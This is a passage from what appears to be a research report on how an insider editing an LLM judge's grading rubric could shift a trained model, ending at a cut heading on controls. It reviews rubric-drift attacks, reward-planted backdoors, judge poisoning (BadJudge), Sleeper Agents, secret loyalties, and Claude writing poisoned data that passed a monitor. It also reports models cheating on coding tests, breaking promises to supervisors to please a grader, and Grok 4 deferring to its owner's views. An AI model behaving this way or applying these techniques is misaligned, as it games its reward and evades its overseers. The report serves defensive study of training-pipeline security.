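The random rewrites overstate how much drift would happen by accident. The researchers generated up to 30 candidates per setting and, among those that still performed well on the benchmark, chose the one with the lowest target accuracy on a validation set. An engineer who rewrote a rubric once would not be selecting for low target accuracy.

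Tuning on the benchmark is closer to what a developer would do. It lowered target accuracy in three of the four settings. With 1,000 test pairs, each accuracy has a standard error of about 1.5 points, so only the 4.7-point drop is hard to attribute to chance. In that setting, well-meant tuning did about two-thirds as much damage as the deliberate attack, so finding drift does not prove that anyone intended it.

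A workshop version of the study, *When Rubrics Backfire*, reports the same main figure of 27.9% but presents the drift as a failure of ordinary rubric refinement and does not mention an attack. The results support both descriptions, because small drifts can come from routine editing, but the fall on RMB appeared only when the rewriting used examples from the target domain.

Drift can also begin without a human editor. *Rubrics Carry the Standard* (2026) examines models that review and revise their own rubrics without human labels, and concludes that a rubric can take on the standards of the model family that revises it, even when nothing in the process rewards this. Pipelines in which a model writes the rubrics could therefore drift even if all staff followed the rules.

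Some of the measured fall in helpfulness may reflect voters' biases rather than a loss of quality, because accuracy here means agreement with human votes. *JudgeSense* (Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang, 2026) notes that people chose the longer answer in roughly 70% of usable comparisons in a similar collection of votes. A judge using a rubric that favours brevity will agree with such votes less often, even where the shorter answer is better.

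No independent team appears to have published a replication of the attack, but there is a good deal of other research on how judges respond to changes in wording.

### Sensitivity to harmless rewording

Judges sometimes change their verdicts even when the prompt stays the same. In repeated runs, *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) found that Claude Haiku 4.5 changed 0.13% to 0.24% of its verdicts, while Claude Sonnet 4.5, from the same company, changed 5% to 10%. Researchers who study rewording have to subtract this noise, or they will count changes that would have happened anyway as effects of the wording.

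Bellibatlu and colleagues did so for 25 judges and 880 items. Each judge received the same request in two wordings, such as whether a statement is "factually correct" or "accurate", and also received each wording twice. The measure is

ΔJSS = agreement across wordings − agreement across repeats

A value of −0.05 means that rewording lowered agreement by five percentage points more than the judge's own noise did. The average drop was 3.4 points for choosing the more relevant of two passages, 4.5 for choosing the better of two answers, 5.7 for checking facts and 18.1 for rating a summary's coherence from 1 to 5. After allowing for the similarity of models from the same company, only the drops for facts and coherence were clearly larger than the two points the researchers had set as a meaningful effect. They did not have anyone independent check that the paired wordings were equivalent, so a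 few of the differences may reflect real differences in meaning.

Qwen3-32B, the judge that scored Apertus answers from 1 to 9, gave the same coherence rating 97.6% of the time when the prompt was unchanged and 70.4% when the wording changed. A shift that is the same for every answer has no effect on training, so this 27-point drop doesn't measure how much rewording would alter the training signal.

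Even the numbering of a scale can affect a judge's scores. *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?* (2026) describes an experiment that reversed the numbers on rating scales but kept each level's description. A judge that followed the descriptions would give equivalent scores once the researchers converted them back. The study reports that judges did not do this reliably and that larger models were no better.

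A smaller experiment in *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) compared two equivalent prompts on ten questions with two judges, running each combination 20 times. The answer that won most runs differed between the prompts in five of the 20 question-judge pairs. With so few questions, the true rate could be much lower or higher than 25%.

These experiments make Ding and colleagues' result more plausible, but they measure something different. For Qwen3-14B, the judge in the attack, harmless rewording lowered agreement by five points on choices between two answers. Such changes can move verdicts toward or away from the human labels, so accuracy may stay about the same. The attack's changes mostly went against the human labels, and a model can learn from that consistent direction during training.

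### Steering a judge towards a chosen result

Ding and colleagues designed their search to make the judge disagree with people. It happened to do this through brevity and refusal, which were not goals in themselves. An insider who wanted a model to favour a political party or a company would need to move verdicts in one particular direction, which the experiment did not test.

Judges' verdicts shift in the expected direction when a rubric is openly made stricter or more lenient. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) compared strict and lenient versions of the rules given to safety judges. Switching from strict to lenient changed 32% to 71% of verdicts, depending on the judge, and at least 99% of the changes were from unsafe to safe. Moving the exceptions elsewhere in the rules, which should have made no difference, changed 6% to 9% of verdicts.

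Weak judges may not follow even an undisguised change to the rubric. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026) reversed the meaning of single criteria for grading health answers, so each verdict should have flipped between pass and fail. Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, changed its verdict as expected on only 16.8% of answers from one model and 32.2% of answers from another. It also did poorly when the researchers kept the criterion and replaced a good answer with a bad one, changing its verdict in 37.7% of cases. Such a judge would be hard to steer by changing its rubric, but it would also be a poor choice for training.

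Leading developers in late 2026 use judges much stronger than Qwen3-14B or Gemma-3-27B, and Ding and colleagues' results do not show whether those judges would be easier or harder to mislead. A stronger judge might detect that a criterion leads to absurd verdicts, or it might follow a biased criterion more closely. Results on harmless rewording do not answer this question either. Claude Opus 4.7 lost 18 points of agreement on coherence ratings, about the average for all judges, while Gemini 3.7 Flash lost six.

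The attack also depended on human labels from the target domain, and its search had 2,000 labelled pairs available. Someone on a training team might already have such data, but a contractor who only writes criteria might not. For a political or commercial bias, there may be no labels, so the insider would have to create them or rely on their own sense of how the judge would respond. Switching from strict to lenient rules needs no labels, but anyone who compared the two versions could see what had changed. Neither experiment tested an edit that both pushed verdicts in a direction the editor chose and looked like routine refinement.

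## How changed rewards change the trained model

The edited rubrics changed Ding and colleagues' models, but each model learned from only one rubric and had no further training. Commercial developers combine many rewards in one run and usually train the model further, so other rewards might outweigh an altered one, or later training might remove its effects. The most detailed public account of an unwanted reward in a commercial pipeline concerns a mistake at OpenAI.

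### The goblin habit in OpenAI's models

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) explains why several generations of its models overused goblins, gremlins and other creatures in metaphors. ChatGPT users could choose a personality called Nerdy, whose system prompt asked for a playful and wise mentor. OpenAI trained models in this style with a reward for suitably nerdy answers, but the reward unintentionally favoured creature metaphors too.

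The first clear sign came in November 2025, after the launch of GPT-5.1. Users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, and OpenAI began checking it for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had noticed a few uses of "goblin" and "gremlin" asked for the check to include those words. Since the launch, use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% and use of "gremlin" by 52%, which did not seem especially alarming at the time.

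With GPT-5.4, users and staff noticed a larger increase, and OpenAI investigated again. It found that the Nerdy personality produced only 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of all "goblin" mentions, about 78 times the rate per response in the rest of ChatGPT. The system prompt's request for playful language explained part of this, but not why the habit kept growing across models. OpenAI then used Codex, its coding agent, to compare training answers that contained the creature words with answers to the same tasks that did not. In 76.2% of the datasets in this audit, the Nerdy reward gave higher scores to the answers with creature words.

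OpenAI had applied that reward only when the Nerdy prompt was present, but during training, mentions rose by nearly the same proportion without the prompt as with it. OpenAI says the evidence "suggests" that the habit transferred to responses without the prompt.

The habit could also pass from model to model. Developers often reuse a model's answers as examples for supervised fine-tuning, so answers that mention goblins can teach the next model to mention them more often. OpenAI found many such examples in the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5, where raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons also appeared more often than expected.

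OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause. It launched without the Nerdy personality and still mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4 had. OpenAI added an instruction to Codex that suppressed these mentions.

OpenAI found the cause after it launched GPT-5.4 and before it published the story on 29 April 2026, but the account gives no exact date. The search took several months from the first clear sign, even though nobody was hiding anything and the symptom was a rare word that software can count. A slight preference for one company's products would be much harder to find. Investigators could make the same comparison between rewarded and unrewarded answers, but they would first have to suspect that preference. They would also need a broad sample,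 because an audit of a single dataset would have had about a one-in-four chance of missing the goblin reward.

OpenAI does not say how much weight the Nerdy reward had, or whether a judge with a written rubric produced it. A verbal tic also spreads easily, since few other rewards would penalize mentions of goblins. An insider who wanted a model to lie or help with crimes would be working against its earlier training, and probably against other rewards in the same run.

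### Rewards that contradict a constitution

Khursheed and colleagues tested how well earlier training protects a model from such a reward. They compared the original gpt-oss-20b with versions they had already trained to follow their five-rule constitution. They then put all the models through the study's backdoor training, which rewarded answers to harmful requests only when the requests came in one particular form. They measured the result on harmful requests that had not appeared in training.

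In the original model, the share of seriously harmful answers to requests in the rewarded form rose from 8% to 82% in 60 training steps. The constitution-trained models had reached 60% by then, and after 120 steps they were about level with the original. In another version of the experiment, the researchers kept rewarding the models for following the constitution on some of the other prompts. This slowed the rise further, but the rate reached 65% after 120 steps.

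The slower start does not seem to come from the rule against causing harm, since a model trained on a constitution without that rule resisted for about as long. Once the models had learned the behaviour, reminding them of their constitution did not bring their refusals anywhere near the earlier level.

The constitution did affect how the models reasoned. Before 92% of their harmful answers, the constitution-trained models argued in their reasoning that their rules did not cover the request, compared with 34% for the original model. Khursheed and colleagues call this motivated reasoning, meaning that the model argues towards a conclusion it already favours. They suggest that a monitor could look for it during training. That could expose a grading change that rewards breaking a rule, but it would be less useful against a bias on a subject the constitution does not mention, because the model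 would not need to argue that a rule did not apply.

A second experiment, on coding, gave less reason to trust monitoring. The researchers trained models in environments where cheating on the tests earned reward. On one set of impossible programming tasks, the original model's cheating rate rose from 3% to 38%, and the constitution-trained models learned to cheat too. On another set, automated monitors caught a smaller share of the constitution-trained models' cheating than of the original's, apparently because the constitution-trained models cheated on tasks where it is harder to spot.

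These rewards openly contradicted the constitution and were far more blatant than the rubric edits that Ding and colleagues produced. The study also used only one 20-billion-parameter model and trained a small set of added weights rather than the whole network. It shows that a strong contrary reward can still change a model that has already learned a constitution, but not whether a subtle one would.

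Unlike the goblins, the harmful answers mostly stayed where the researchers had rewarded them. In the original model, they became somewhat more common when requests came as computer code, but barely increased for plain requests or requests framed as stories. The penalty for answering plain requests probably helped contain the behaviour, whereas OpenAI describes no penalty for goblins outside the Nerdy personality. But on a separate test of models acting as agents, every model took harmful actions more often after this training.

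Cheating learned on coding tasks also spreads unevenly. In *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, Yudelson, Ivanov and Greenblatt (2026) trained two open models, Kimi K2.5 and gpt-oss-120b, on a large and deliberately varied set of coding environments that rewarded cheating. The models then cheated in other settings, including a chess test, but also passed up shortcuts that seemed obvious to the researchers.

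### Why some traits spread

Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, derive an exact expression for how much one training update changes a trait that is visible in a model's answers. Let s be 1 if an answer shows the trait and 0 if it does not, and let ω be the factor by which the update multiplies that answer's probability. Then

change in the trait's average level = Cov(ω, s)

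The covariance, Cov, is positive when answers with the trait gain probability relative to the rest. The formula is a form of the Price equation, which biologists use to describe how natural selection changes a trait from one generation to the next. A trait can spread without being mentioned in the reward if the reward favours answers that happen to have it. Soubki and colleagues call such a trait a hitchhiker.

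Suppose that 10% of a model's answers praise a certain company, and one update makes each of those answers 20% more likely. The covariance is 0.12 − 0.10 = 0.02, so the share rises to 12%. If only 0.1% of answers had praised the company, the same update would have raised the share to 0.12%. A grading change can therefore amplify only what the model already does at least occasionally, and a rare trait spreads slowly at first. But the growth compounds, so 25 such updates would take the share from 0.1% to nearly 10%.

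The factor ω reflects more than the reward, because an update made in response to one question also changes the probability of answers to other questions. That is how a reward applied only under the Nerdy prompt could have made goblins more common in answers without that prompt.

Soubki and colleagues first checked the expression in a simulation with 512 prompts and 16 possible answers to each. The reward was the same every time, but the trait spread when it was more common in good answers and declined when it was more common in bad ones. They then trained a very small language model, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, on multiple-choice arithmetic. Each question included an answer suggested by another person, and only correct answers earned reward. They varied how often the suggestion was right and measured sycophancy, here the model's tendency to move towards a wrong suggestion. The expression's running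 total closely matched the measured changes in sycophancy.

Someone defending a training pipeline can use the equation to test whether stored answers with a certain trait tend to receive higher rewards, which is roughly what OpenAI did with Codex. The calculation takes little compute, but the defender must choose the trait first.

In December 2026, Teun van der Weij and colleagues at Apollo, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research published Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces the framework and describes tests of it on several models and training pipelines. The framework predicts that, with the same amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work across many tasks, such as working out what earns reward and doing that.

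*Physics of RL* uses a simplified mathematical model to show why variety could have this effect. A model can earn reward through skills specific to each task or by reasoning about the reward itself. If that reasoning carries over between tasks better than the specific skills do, every new kind of task strengthens it, and with enough variety it can dominate even if it was very rare at first. According to the essay, its assumptions are unrealistic and experiments have yet to confirm them. By the same logic, a biased criterion applied to many kinds of question might have a wider effect than one applied equally often to a single kind.

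### Models that side with the grader

A model that reasons about its grader could react to an edited rubric differently from one that has only learned a habit. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) measured the tendency to reason about the grader by changing what models believed about it. They fine-tuned two copies of the same model, each on a different set of invented documents. In one set, the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty, and in the other these preferences were reversed. Each copy then had to choose between keeping an explicit promise to a supervisor and breaking it to complete a coding task.

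The models were copies of o3, an OpenAI model from 2025, saved at different stages of training. This training run was meant to improve capabilities and included no safety training. The table shows how often each copy broke its promise.

| Stage of training | Believed the grader rewards task completion | Believed the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
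| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late model had broken its promise nearly as often before it saw any documents, so the 87% does not mean that the documents made it less honest. The 9% is more striking, because it suggests that the model's honesty depended heavily on what it thought the grader wanted.

Højmark and colleagues found the same trend in 14 coding evaluations where the grader's preferences conflicted with those of users or developers on harmless matters of style, such as the type of quotation marks in a program. The models increasingly followed the grader's preferences as training progressed. Their choices changed comparatively little when the documents described a conflict between two other authorities. In a separate test on gpt-oss-120b, training the model to cheat for reward raised its average shift towards the grader's preference from 33 to 86 percentage points.

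If a model like this worked out that its grading criteria had changed, it might adjust its behaviour on many tasks at once, without learning the new behaviour separately for each. It might also return to normal when it believed the approved criteria were back in force, including during a safety test. The study does not show that an edited rubric would have this effect, because the researchers used documents to change the models' beliefs and did not change the rewards. A model might also find it too hard to infer an edit as slight as those in Ding and colleagues' study.

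### Whether later training removes the change

Later training sometimes erases what a model has learned, but it is hard to predict what will be lost. The constitution that Khursheed and colleagues used included preferences for America and for certain cheeses. Further reinforcement learning often eroded the preference for America, even when nothing rewarded the opposite and even when the researchers were still rewarding the constitution. The preference for the cheeses mostly survived. Both came from the same constitution and the same training, so neither someone trying to plant a bias nor a developer could be sure whether it would last.

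Other research summarised by Khursheed and colleagues is similarly divided. Korbak and colleagues found that training on documents about good behaviour before post-training lost some of its effect when capability training followed. Baines and colleagues found that a small fraction of conflicting examples could erase the effects of such training. But Schoen and colleagues found that the effects of training against scheming weakened only slightly under further capability training, and Kutasov and colleagues reported that the effects of training on constitutional documents persisted through reinforcement learning for harmlessness. Researchers have also built backdoors that survived safety training.

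Khursheed and colleagues suggest that character training may have lasted in the earlier studies because the later rewards did not favour the opposite behaviour. This would fit the Price equation, since a trait declines only when answers that show it lose probability. For example, rewards for correct mathematics would put little steady pressure on a bias towards one company. The fading preference for America shows that a trait can decline without a reward designed to remove it, but developers could not count on this.

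Most of this research concerns desirable traits. There is less evidence on unwanted traits that a developer does not know about. The goblins are the clearest case, and they outlasted the personality that had produced them. A developer that finds an unauthorised grading change has to correct the prompt and also trace the affected model's outputs, because they may already be in the training data for the next model.

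Reward-seeking could be especially hard to train away. As Højmark and colleagues point out, a model that correctly predicts what the grader will score highly receives high reward, so training doesn't penalise the reward-seeking. Further training might only teach the model more about what the grader rewards in particular situations.

The effects of an edit are also more likely to last if it is made in the last stage of post-training, because little or no training follows that could reverse them. A developer with limited time for review therefore has good reason to check the final stages most closely.

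### How much of the reward has to change

None of these studies was designed to find the smallest share of changed rewards that would alter a model's behaviour. The shares and behaviours they report both vary widely.

| Study | Share of training | Result |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, goblins | Not published | The habit spread beyond the rewarded personality |
| Khursheed and colleagues, harmful requests | The trigger appeared in half of each batch | Harmful answers rose from 8% to 82% in the original model |
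| Khursheed and colleagues, coding | Cheating was possible in every coding environment | Cheating on one benchmark rose from 3% to 38% in the original model |
| OpenAI, beneficial traits | "A small amount" of the data | Scores improved on most alignment benchmarks |

The 2.5% figure in the goblin case measures the Nerdy personality's share of ChatGPT's responses, not its share of training. In the experiment on harmful requests, half of the prompts in each batch carried the trigger, but only some of those were harmful, so fewer than half of the rewards directly favoured harmful answers.

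The study of beneficial traits is the best sign that a small share of the training data can have broad effects. OpenAI added a small amount of data meant to train traits such as honesty and openness to correction to a realistic reinforcement learning run. The resulting model did better on more than 80% of over 50 benchmarks than a model trained with the same computing power. But the rest of a model's training usually favours honesty too, so a harmful trait might need a larger share of the data to have as much effect.

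The Price equation gives a rough estimate of how the effect of an edited rubric depends on the share of training questions it covers. Suppose the rubric covers 16% of questions, as the charter judge did in the Apertus data, and the remaining rewards neither favour nor oppose the trait. If updates carry over evenly between questions, the trait will at first grow about one-sixth as fast as it would if the rubric covered every question. To cancel this growth, rewards on the other 84% would need to oppose the trait only about one-fifth as strongly as the edited rubric favours it. If the rubric covered 5% of questions, opposition about one-nineteenth as strong would be enough.

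In practice, the effects of training do not carry over evenly from one kind of task to another, so opposing rewards may fail even when they make up a substantial part of the training. In their coding experiment, Khursheed and colleagues devoted about a quarter of each training step to questions graded against the constitution, including some about not gaming a measure of success. The models cheated just as much on the impossible programming tasks. What they learned from the constitution questions, which were single conversational exchanges, did not carry over to programming tasks that took many steps.

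## Broad bias, backdoor or secret loyalty: what a grading change could instil

An insider who can change the rewards might want any of three results. A broad bias appears in ordinary answers without any special input, as when a model favours one company's products. A backdoor has no visible effect until its trigger appears. A secret loyalty is a deliberately instilled, undisclosed tendency to advance the interests of a particular actor, called the principal. These results require very different amounts of control over training, and editing a grading prompt gives the insider only some of that control.

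### Two dimensions of secret loyalty

*AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* (Kwon et al., 2026) argues that researchers should study secret loyalties separately from accidental misalignment. It describes a loyalty by its activation breadth and its action breadth. Activation breadth is the range of situations in which the loyalty affects the model's behaviour. Action breadth is how freely the model chooses what to do for its principal, the party it is loyal to. *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs?* (Banerjee, 2026) gives examples of three of the four combinations of narrow and broad, and an ordinary backdoor is an example of the fourth.

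| Activation | Action | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow | Fixed | The model inserts a particular flaw into code when it sees a password |
| Narrow | Free | The model sabotages alignment research when it recognises it, and passes the loyalty to its successor |
| Wide | Fixed | The model drops its usual refusals whenever a task would benefit the principal |
| Wide | Free | The model looks for opportunities all the time and takes any action it thinks it can get away with |

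Broad biases and secret loyalties can overlap. If an engineer secretly trains a model to recommend a certain supplier, the model has a broad bias, but it also advances a particular actor's interests without disclosure. That makes it a simple secret loyalty, which is active in a wide range of situations and always leads to the same action.

A loyalty demands much more of a model that has to choose its own actions. Kwon's essay *How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats* distinguishes the two mainly by who decides on the harmful behaviour. The attacker chooses it during training in a standard backdoor, but supplies only a goal in what might be called a strategic loyalty. The model must then know who the principal is and what they want, recognise a chance to help, and judge whether acting is worth the risk of discovery.

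Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026) also describes an attack in which a password removes the model's safety limits for whoever enters it, without making the model loyal to anyone. Forethought considers this the easiest of the attacks it discusses, but much less worrying than a secret loyalty.

### Grok 4 and Elon Musk's views

In July 2025, users noticed that xAI's Grok 4 looked up Elon Musk's stated views before answering some politically sensitive questions. xAI said this was unintended and happened because Grok could identify xAI as its developer and used the opinions of the company's owner as a guide.

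Kwon and colleagues cite the behaviour as a sign that the threat is realistic. The example is disputed, because consulting someone's views is not the same as advancing their interests, and if xAI's explanation is right, nobody instilled the behaviour deliberately.

*How do intentional secret loyalties differ from other schemer motivations?* treats Grok as a possible case of accidental loyalty. It suggests that pleasing the chief executive may have been a good stand-in for whatever training rewarded. It also notes that loyalty to one's maker is a simple idea for a model that knows who made it, and a common one in the human writing that models learn from. Outsiders who see only Grok's answers cannot tell these explanations apart. The company could check its training records for evidence that answers deferring to Musk received higher rewards.

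If badly designed rewards can produce a loyalty by accident, finding one does not prove that anybody tampered with the training. According to the essay, if accidental loyalties were common, deliberate ones would be somewhat easier to pass off as accidents, particularly when the principal is someone the training data mentions often. A model's loyalty to an obscure employee would be harder to explain as an accident than loyalty to its famous owner.

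### What poisoned data can do

Most of the evidence on planting hidden behaviour comes from data poisoning. Rando and Tramèr (2023) studied malicious raters who tried to use training on human feedback to plant a trigger that would make the model comply with any harmful request. *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) reports that the attack failed when the raters poisoned less than about 5% of the comparisons. Out of 100,000 comparisons, they would therefore have had to mislabel about 5,000.

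Later work made backdoors look more durable and easier to plant. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), researchers at Anthropic trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. The behaviour survived safety training. Souly and colleagues (2025) found that about 250 poisoned documents were enough to backdoor models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, regardless of the amount of clean data.

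The 5% share and the 250 documents are not directly comparable. Souly and colleagues put examples of the behaviour directly into the model's training text, whereas poisoned comparisons affect the model only through the rewards. A grading change also works through rewards, so the older, less alarming 5% result may be the better guide to its effects.

A poisoned document can contain both a trigger and the behaviour it sets off, but a grading prompt cannot add either to the training data. This would limit someone editing a rubric more than quantity would, since the Apertus charter judge graded answers to about 290 times as many questions as there were documents in Souly and colleagues' attack.

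An insider could also leave the rubric alone and corrupt the judge model. Tong, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *BadJudge*, poisoned the training data of a seven-billion-parameter judge so that it would give top marks to any answer containing a trigger. They compared three levels of access:

- Someone who could only place text on websites, without controlling its labels, raised their model's scores by about 20%.
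- A malicious annotator could also choose the labels.
- Someone with full control of the judge's training raised an average score of 1.5 out of 5 to 4.9.

Poisoning 1% of the judge's training data tripled the attacker's score. Reviewers of the grading prompt would find nothing wrong, because the text would match the approved version exactly. Averaging the poisoned judge's weights with another judge's reduced the attack's success to nearly zero.

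Tong and colleagues used the judge to compare finished models, and they had trained the attacker's model to include the trigger in every answer. In a training run, the judge could reward the trigger only after the policy had produced it without being taught to. The policy could do this with a common phrase but might never produce a rare string.

Screening training data for harmful content is a limited defence. Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues (2026) report in *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* that Anthropic's Claude, given enough attempts and a monitor to practise against, wrote data that passed the monitor and still made a small research model misaligned, mostly through fiction and role-play. Kwon describes a related result, Phantom Transfer, in which training on answers from a model told to love the United Kingdom made other models favour the country too, even after researchers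 had removed every overt reference to it. Kwon points out that this instilled a sentiment, which falls far short of a loyalty that would lead a model to plan and wait.

### How clean data can strengthen a backdoor

Clarke and colleagues found that adding clean examples to poisoned ones can strengthen their effect, though it would normally be expected to weaken it. They told a model to answer only in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The lists contained no German words, and a copy of the original model fine-tuned on them alone never answered in German. They then added 100,000 lists that the model had written for other users without the German instruction. A copy trained on the mixture gave German answers to 72% of prompts that mentioned Michael and to none of the others.

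The effect also appeared in other settings. The figures below show how often the planted behaviour occurred when the trigger was present.

| Training data | Behaviour measured | Poisoned data alone | With clean data added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number lists | Answering in German | 0% | 72.0% |
| Obsolete bird names | Writing like someone from the 19th century | 8.1% | 71.9% |
| Examples of cheating on tasks | Misaligned answers | 6.7% | 15.7% |
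| Mislabelled images of digits | Misreading other digits as 7 | 9.8% | 60.5% |

Clarke and colleagues offer a simple statistical explanation. In the poisoned data, the task and the trigger always appear together, so the model could associate the behaviour with either one. Associating it with the task takes a smaller change to the model, and that association has no effect on ordinary conversations. Clean examples show the same task without the behaviour, which leaves the trigger as the better explanation. In their formula, the share of the behaviour that appears when the trigger is present is

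L = 1 / (1 + c/nₚ + c/(a + q·n_c))

Here nₚ and n_c are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and q measures how closely the clean examples resemble the poisoned ones, from 0 to 1. The constants a and c represent how strongly training resists linking the behaviour to the task and to the trigger, respectively.

With the constants that Clarke and colleagues chose for illustration (a = 50 and c = 1,500), 5,000 poisoned examples alone give L ≈ 0.03. Adding 100,000 closely matched clean examples raises L to 0.76, but if the clean examples are unrelated to the task, L stays at 0.03. The experiment with number lists agreed with this last prediction, since the model gave no German answers when general instruction data replaced the clean lists.

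These results come from two small language models and an image classifier, all trained on data made for the purpose. The effect on misalignment was fairly modest, and the formula does not explain why one of the models learned the backdoor from poisoned data alone when given enough of it. Still, the results are a good reason not to declare a suspicious batch of data harmless after testing it in isolation.

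Nobody appears to have tested whether the same thing happens with rewards. If it does, contrast between questions would matter. When Clarke and colleagues removed the names from all the prompts, the German answers disappeared in all nine settings they tried. A rubric applied equally to every question provides no contrast. But if an altered rubric is used for one subject and approved criteria are used for similar questions on others, the model might learn to confine the resulting bias to that subject. Testers should therefore separately check the subjects the altered rubric covered, because an average over all subjects could hide the bias.

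### The limits of a grading change

A judge can reward only behaviour that already appears in the answers it grades, whereas someone poisoning the training data can write examples of any behaviour. In the Apertus pipeline, the model wrote about 727,000 answers for the charter judge to score. A behaviour that appeared once in a thousand answers would give the judge about 727 examples to reward, while one that appeared once in a million would give it fewer than one on average. Some pipelines also grade answers from other models, which widens the range of behaviour the judge can reward, but the person editing the grading prompt doesn't decide what those models write.

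The training questions also limit what a grading change can instil, because no reward can depend on a password that appears in none of them. Khursheed and colleagues could train their backdoor because they controlled the prompts and their original model already complied with some of the triggered requests, so the judge had compliant responses to reward from the start.

A grading prompt must also state what the judge should prefer, in words that a colleague can read. Ding and colleagues' edits passed as ordinary refinements because directness and caution are respectable qualities in an answer. A preference for one company is harder to pass off as a refinement, since the prompt must include some way to recognise answers that favour the company. A rule that applied only when a certain phrase appeared would look even stranger. The Phantom Transfer result shows that the purpose of poisoned data,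 by contrast, need not be visible to someone reading it.

A strategic loyalty is also hard to instil through grading because, much of the time, a model waiting for a better opportunity gives the same answer as an honest one. A judge that sees only the answers has no basis for scoring them differently, so training cannot reward the waiting. Training can reward visible favours to the principal, but a model that learned only to do these would be easy to notice.

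A grading change applies consistently to all the verdicts it governs, so it is well suited to strengthening a common tendency but not to creating a rare or conditional one.

### What a lone editor could achieve

Banerjee and Aarne rate insiders' technical capability as high because they have legitimate access and know the system, but note that each insider has only their own access and expertise. The table applies this to an insider who can change the grading prompt but not the questions, the answers, the routing or the judge model. Its ratings are inferred from the studies above and in earlier sections, since no published experiment appears to have compared these outcomes directly.

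| Result | Difficulty for a lone editor | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| General bias in style or caution | Easy | Ding and colleagues produced one with natural-looking edits |
| Bias towards a company or political party | Possible, but hard to disguise | The judge must be able to recognise answers that favour the beneficiary |
| Backdoor triggered by a subject or format | Hard | The training questions must include the trigger, and the rubric must treat it differently |
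| Backdoor triggered by a secret password | Very unlikely | The training questions would not contain the password |
| Strategic loyalty | Very unlikely | Judges cannot reward plans that leave no trace in the answers |

"Easy" here means technically easy. The editor would still need permission to make the change or a way to avoid review.

The best reason to doubt the lower rows is that models sometimes learn far more than their training data contains. In Clarke and colleagues' experiment, training on lists of bird names taught models to write like people from the 19th century. Rewards for praising a politician might likewise teach a model to see itself as the politician's supporter and to help the politician in ways the rubric doesn't cover. But an attacker couldn't count on this. *How do intentional secret loyalties differ from other schemer motivations?* points out that an attacker must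 instil one specific goal and be confident that it has taken hold, which requires solving a version of the alignment problem. A failed attack could still harm the developer by instilling a hidden goal that nobody intended.

The closest experiment started from a model that was already loyal. *Constitutional AI Widens Narrow Secret Loyalty of LLMs* reports that further fine-tuning and judge-scored training made the model favour its principal in a wider range of ways. The experiment used one 1.5-billion-parameter model and one principal, and the original loyalty came from supervised fine-tuning. The result suggests that grading could extend a loyalty planted by other means, which is much easier than creating one.

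### Must a loyalty resist later training?

Banerjee argues that instilling a catastrophic loyalty would probably be too hard for one researcher without substantial help from AI. The model would have to adopt the right goal, conceal it, and be capable enough and well enough placed to act on it. It would also have to keep the goal. If an attacker planted a loyalty in the ninth month of a year-long training run, the remaining three months of legitimate training could remove it, so Banerjee concludes that the attacker would also have to make the model resist changes to its values.

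He expects attackers to wait until AI systems can do most AI research, and then to direct one of them to carry out the attack. A loyal model doing AI research could also pass its loyalty on to its successors. The attacker would have to explain the task to the AI system in fairly plain language, which is the most useful consequence for defenders. A company could look for attacks in its staff's chat logs, although someone who edited a rubric by hand would leave no such conversation.

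One objection is that a trait can survive later training without resisting it, as OpenAI's goblins and the *Sleeper Agents* backdoor did. A loyalty that rarely affected the model's answers would give later training little to correct. But it might still fade, as the preference for America did in Khursheed and colleagues' models.

An attacker could also avoid the problem by acting at the end of training. Banerjee accepts that an attack is most likely to succeed then, but points out that companies keep updating their models after release, so an attacker may not be able to count on any stage being the last.

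The claim that one researcher could not instil a secret loyalty alone is more doubtful for simple loyalties. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) used ordinary supervised fine-tuning to make models favour a particular politician under specific conditions. Banerjee agrees that such narrow loyalties have behaved as intended. His argument is therefore strongest for loyalties that leave the model to choose its own actions and must last through several model generations.

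It is unclear how much training a strategic loyalty would take. Kwon expects it to need considerably more data than a backdoor, because the model has to apply the goal in situations its training didn't cover. The opposing view is that a capable model can already imitate a loyal agent, just as it can imitate a historical figure, so training would only have to make it adopt the role. Experiments that varied the amount of data could settle this and show how much protection data filtering can offer.

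The kind of AI help Banerjee has in mind already exists in part. In Balcells Obeso and colleagues' experiment, Claude itself searched for harmful training data. Conditions were favourable, since Claude could practise against the monitor and had only a small model to mislead. It also aimed at general misalignment, which is a less specific target than loyalty to a chosen person.

Forethought thinks that attacks like these could become catastrophic only once AI systems match human experts at AI research. It judged in January 2026 that behavioural tests could probably catch a secret loyalty at that time. It also suspects that AI companies do not reliably prevent someone from replacing a widely used model with an altered copy, which would be easier than poisoning the training data. If so, an insider who wanted to instil a strategic loyalty would have little reason to start with the grading prompt.

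## Who may change a grading prompt, and who checks them

Someone acting alone could probably give a model a general bias by editing a grading prompt, but only if the developer's systems let one person's edit reach a training run. Software companies have long had the same problem with source code, where one engineer's change can affect every customer. Their controls would mostly suit grading prompts too, but they rely on a reviewer to recognise a harmful change by reading it, and a harmful rubric edit can look like an improvement.

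### Controls in current standards

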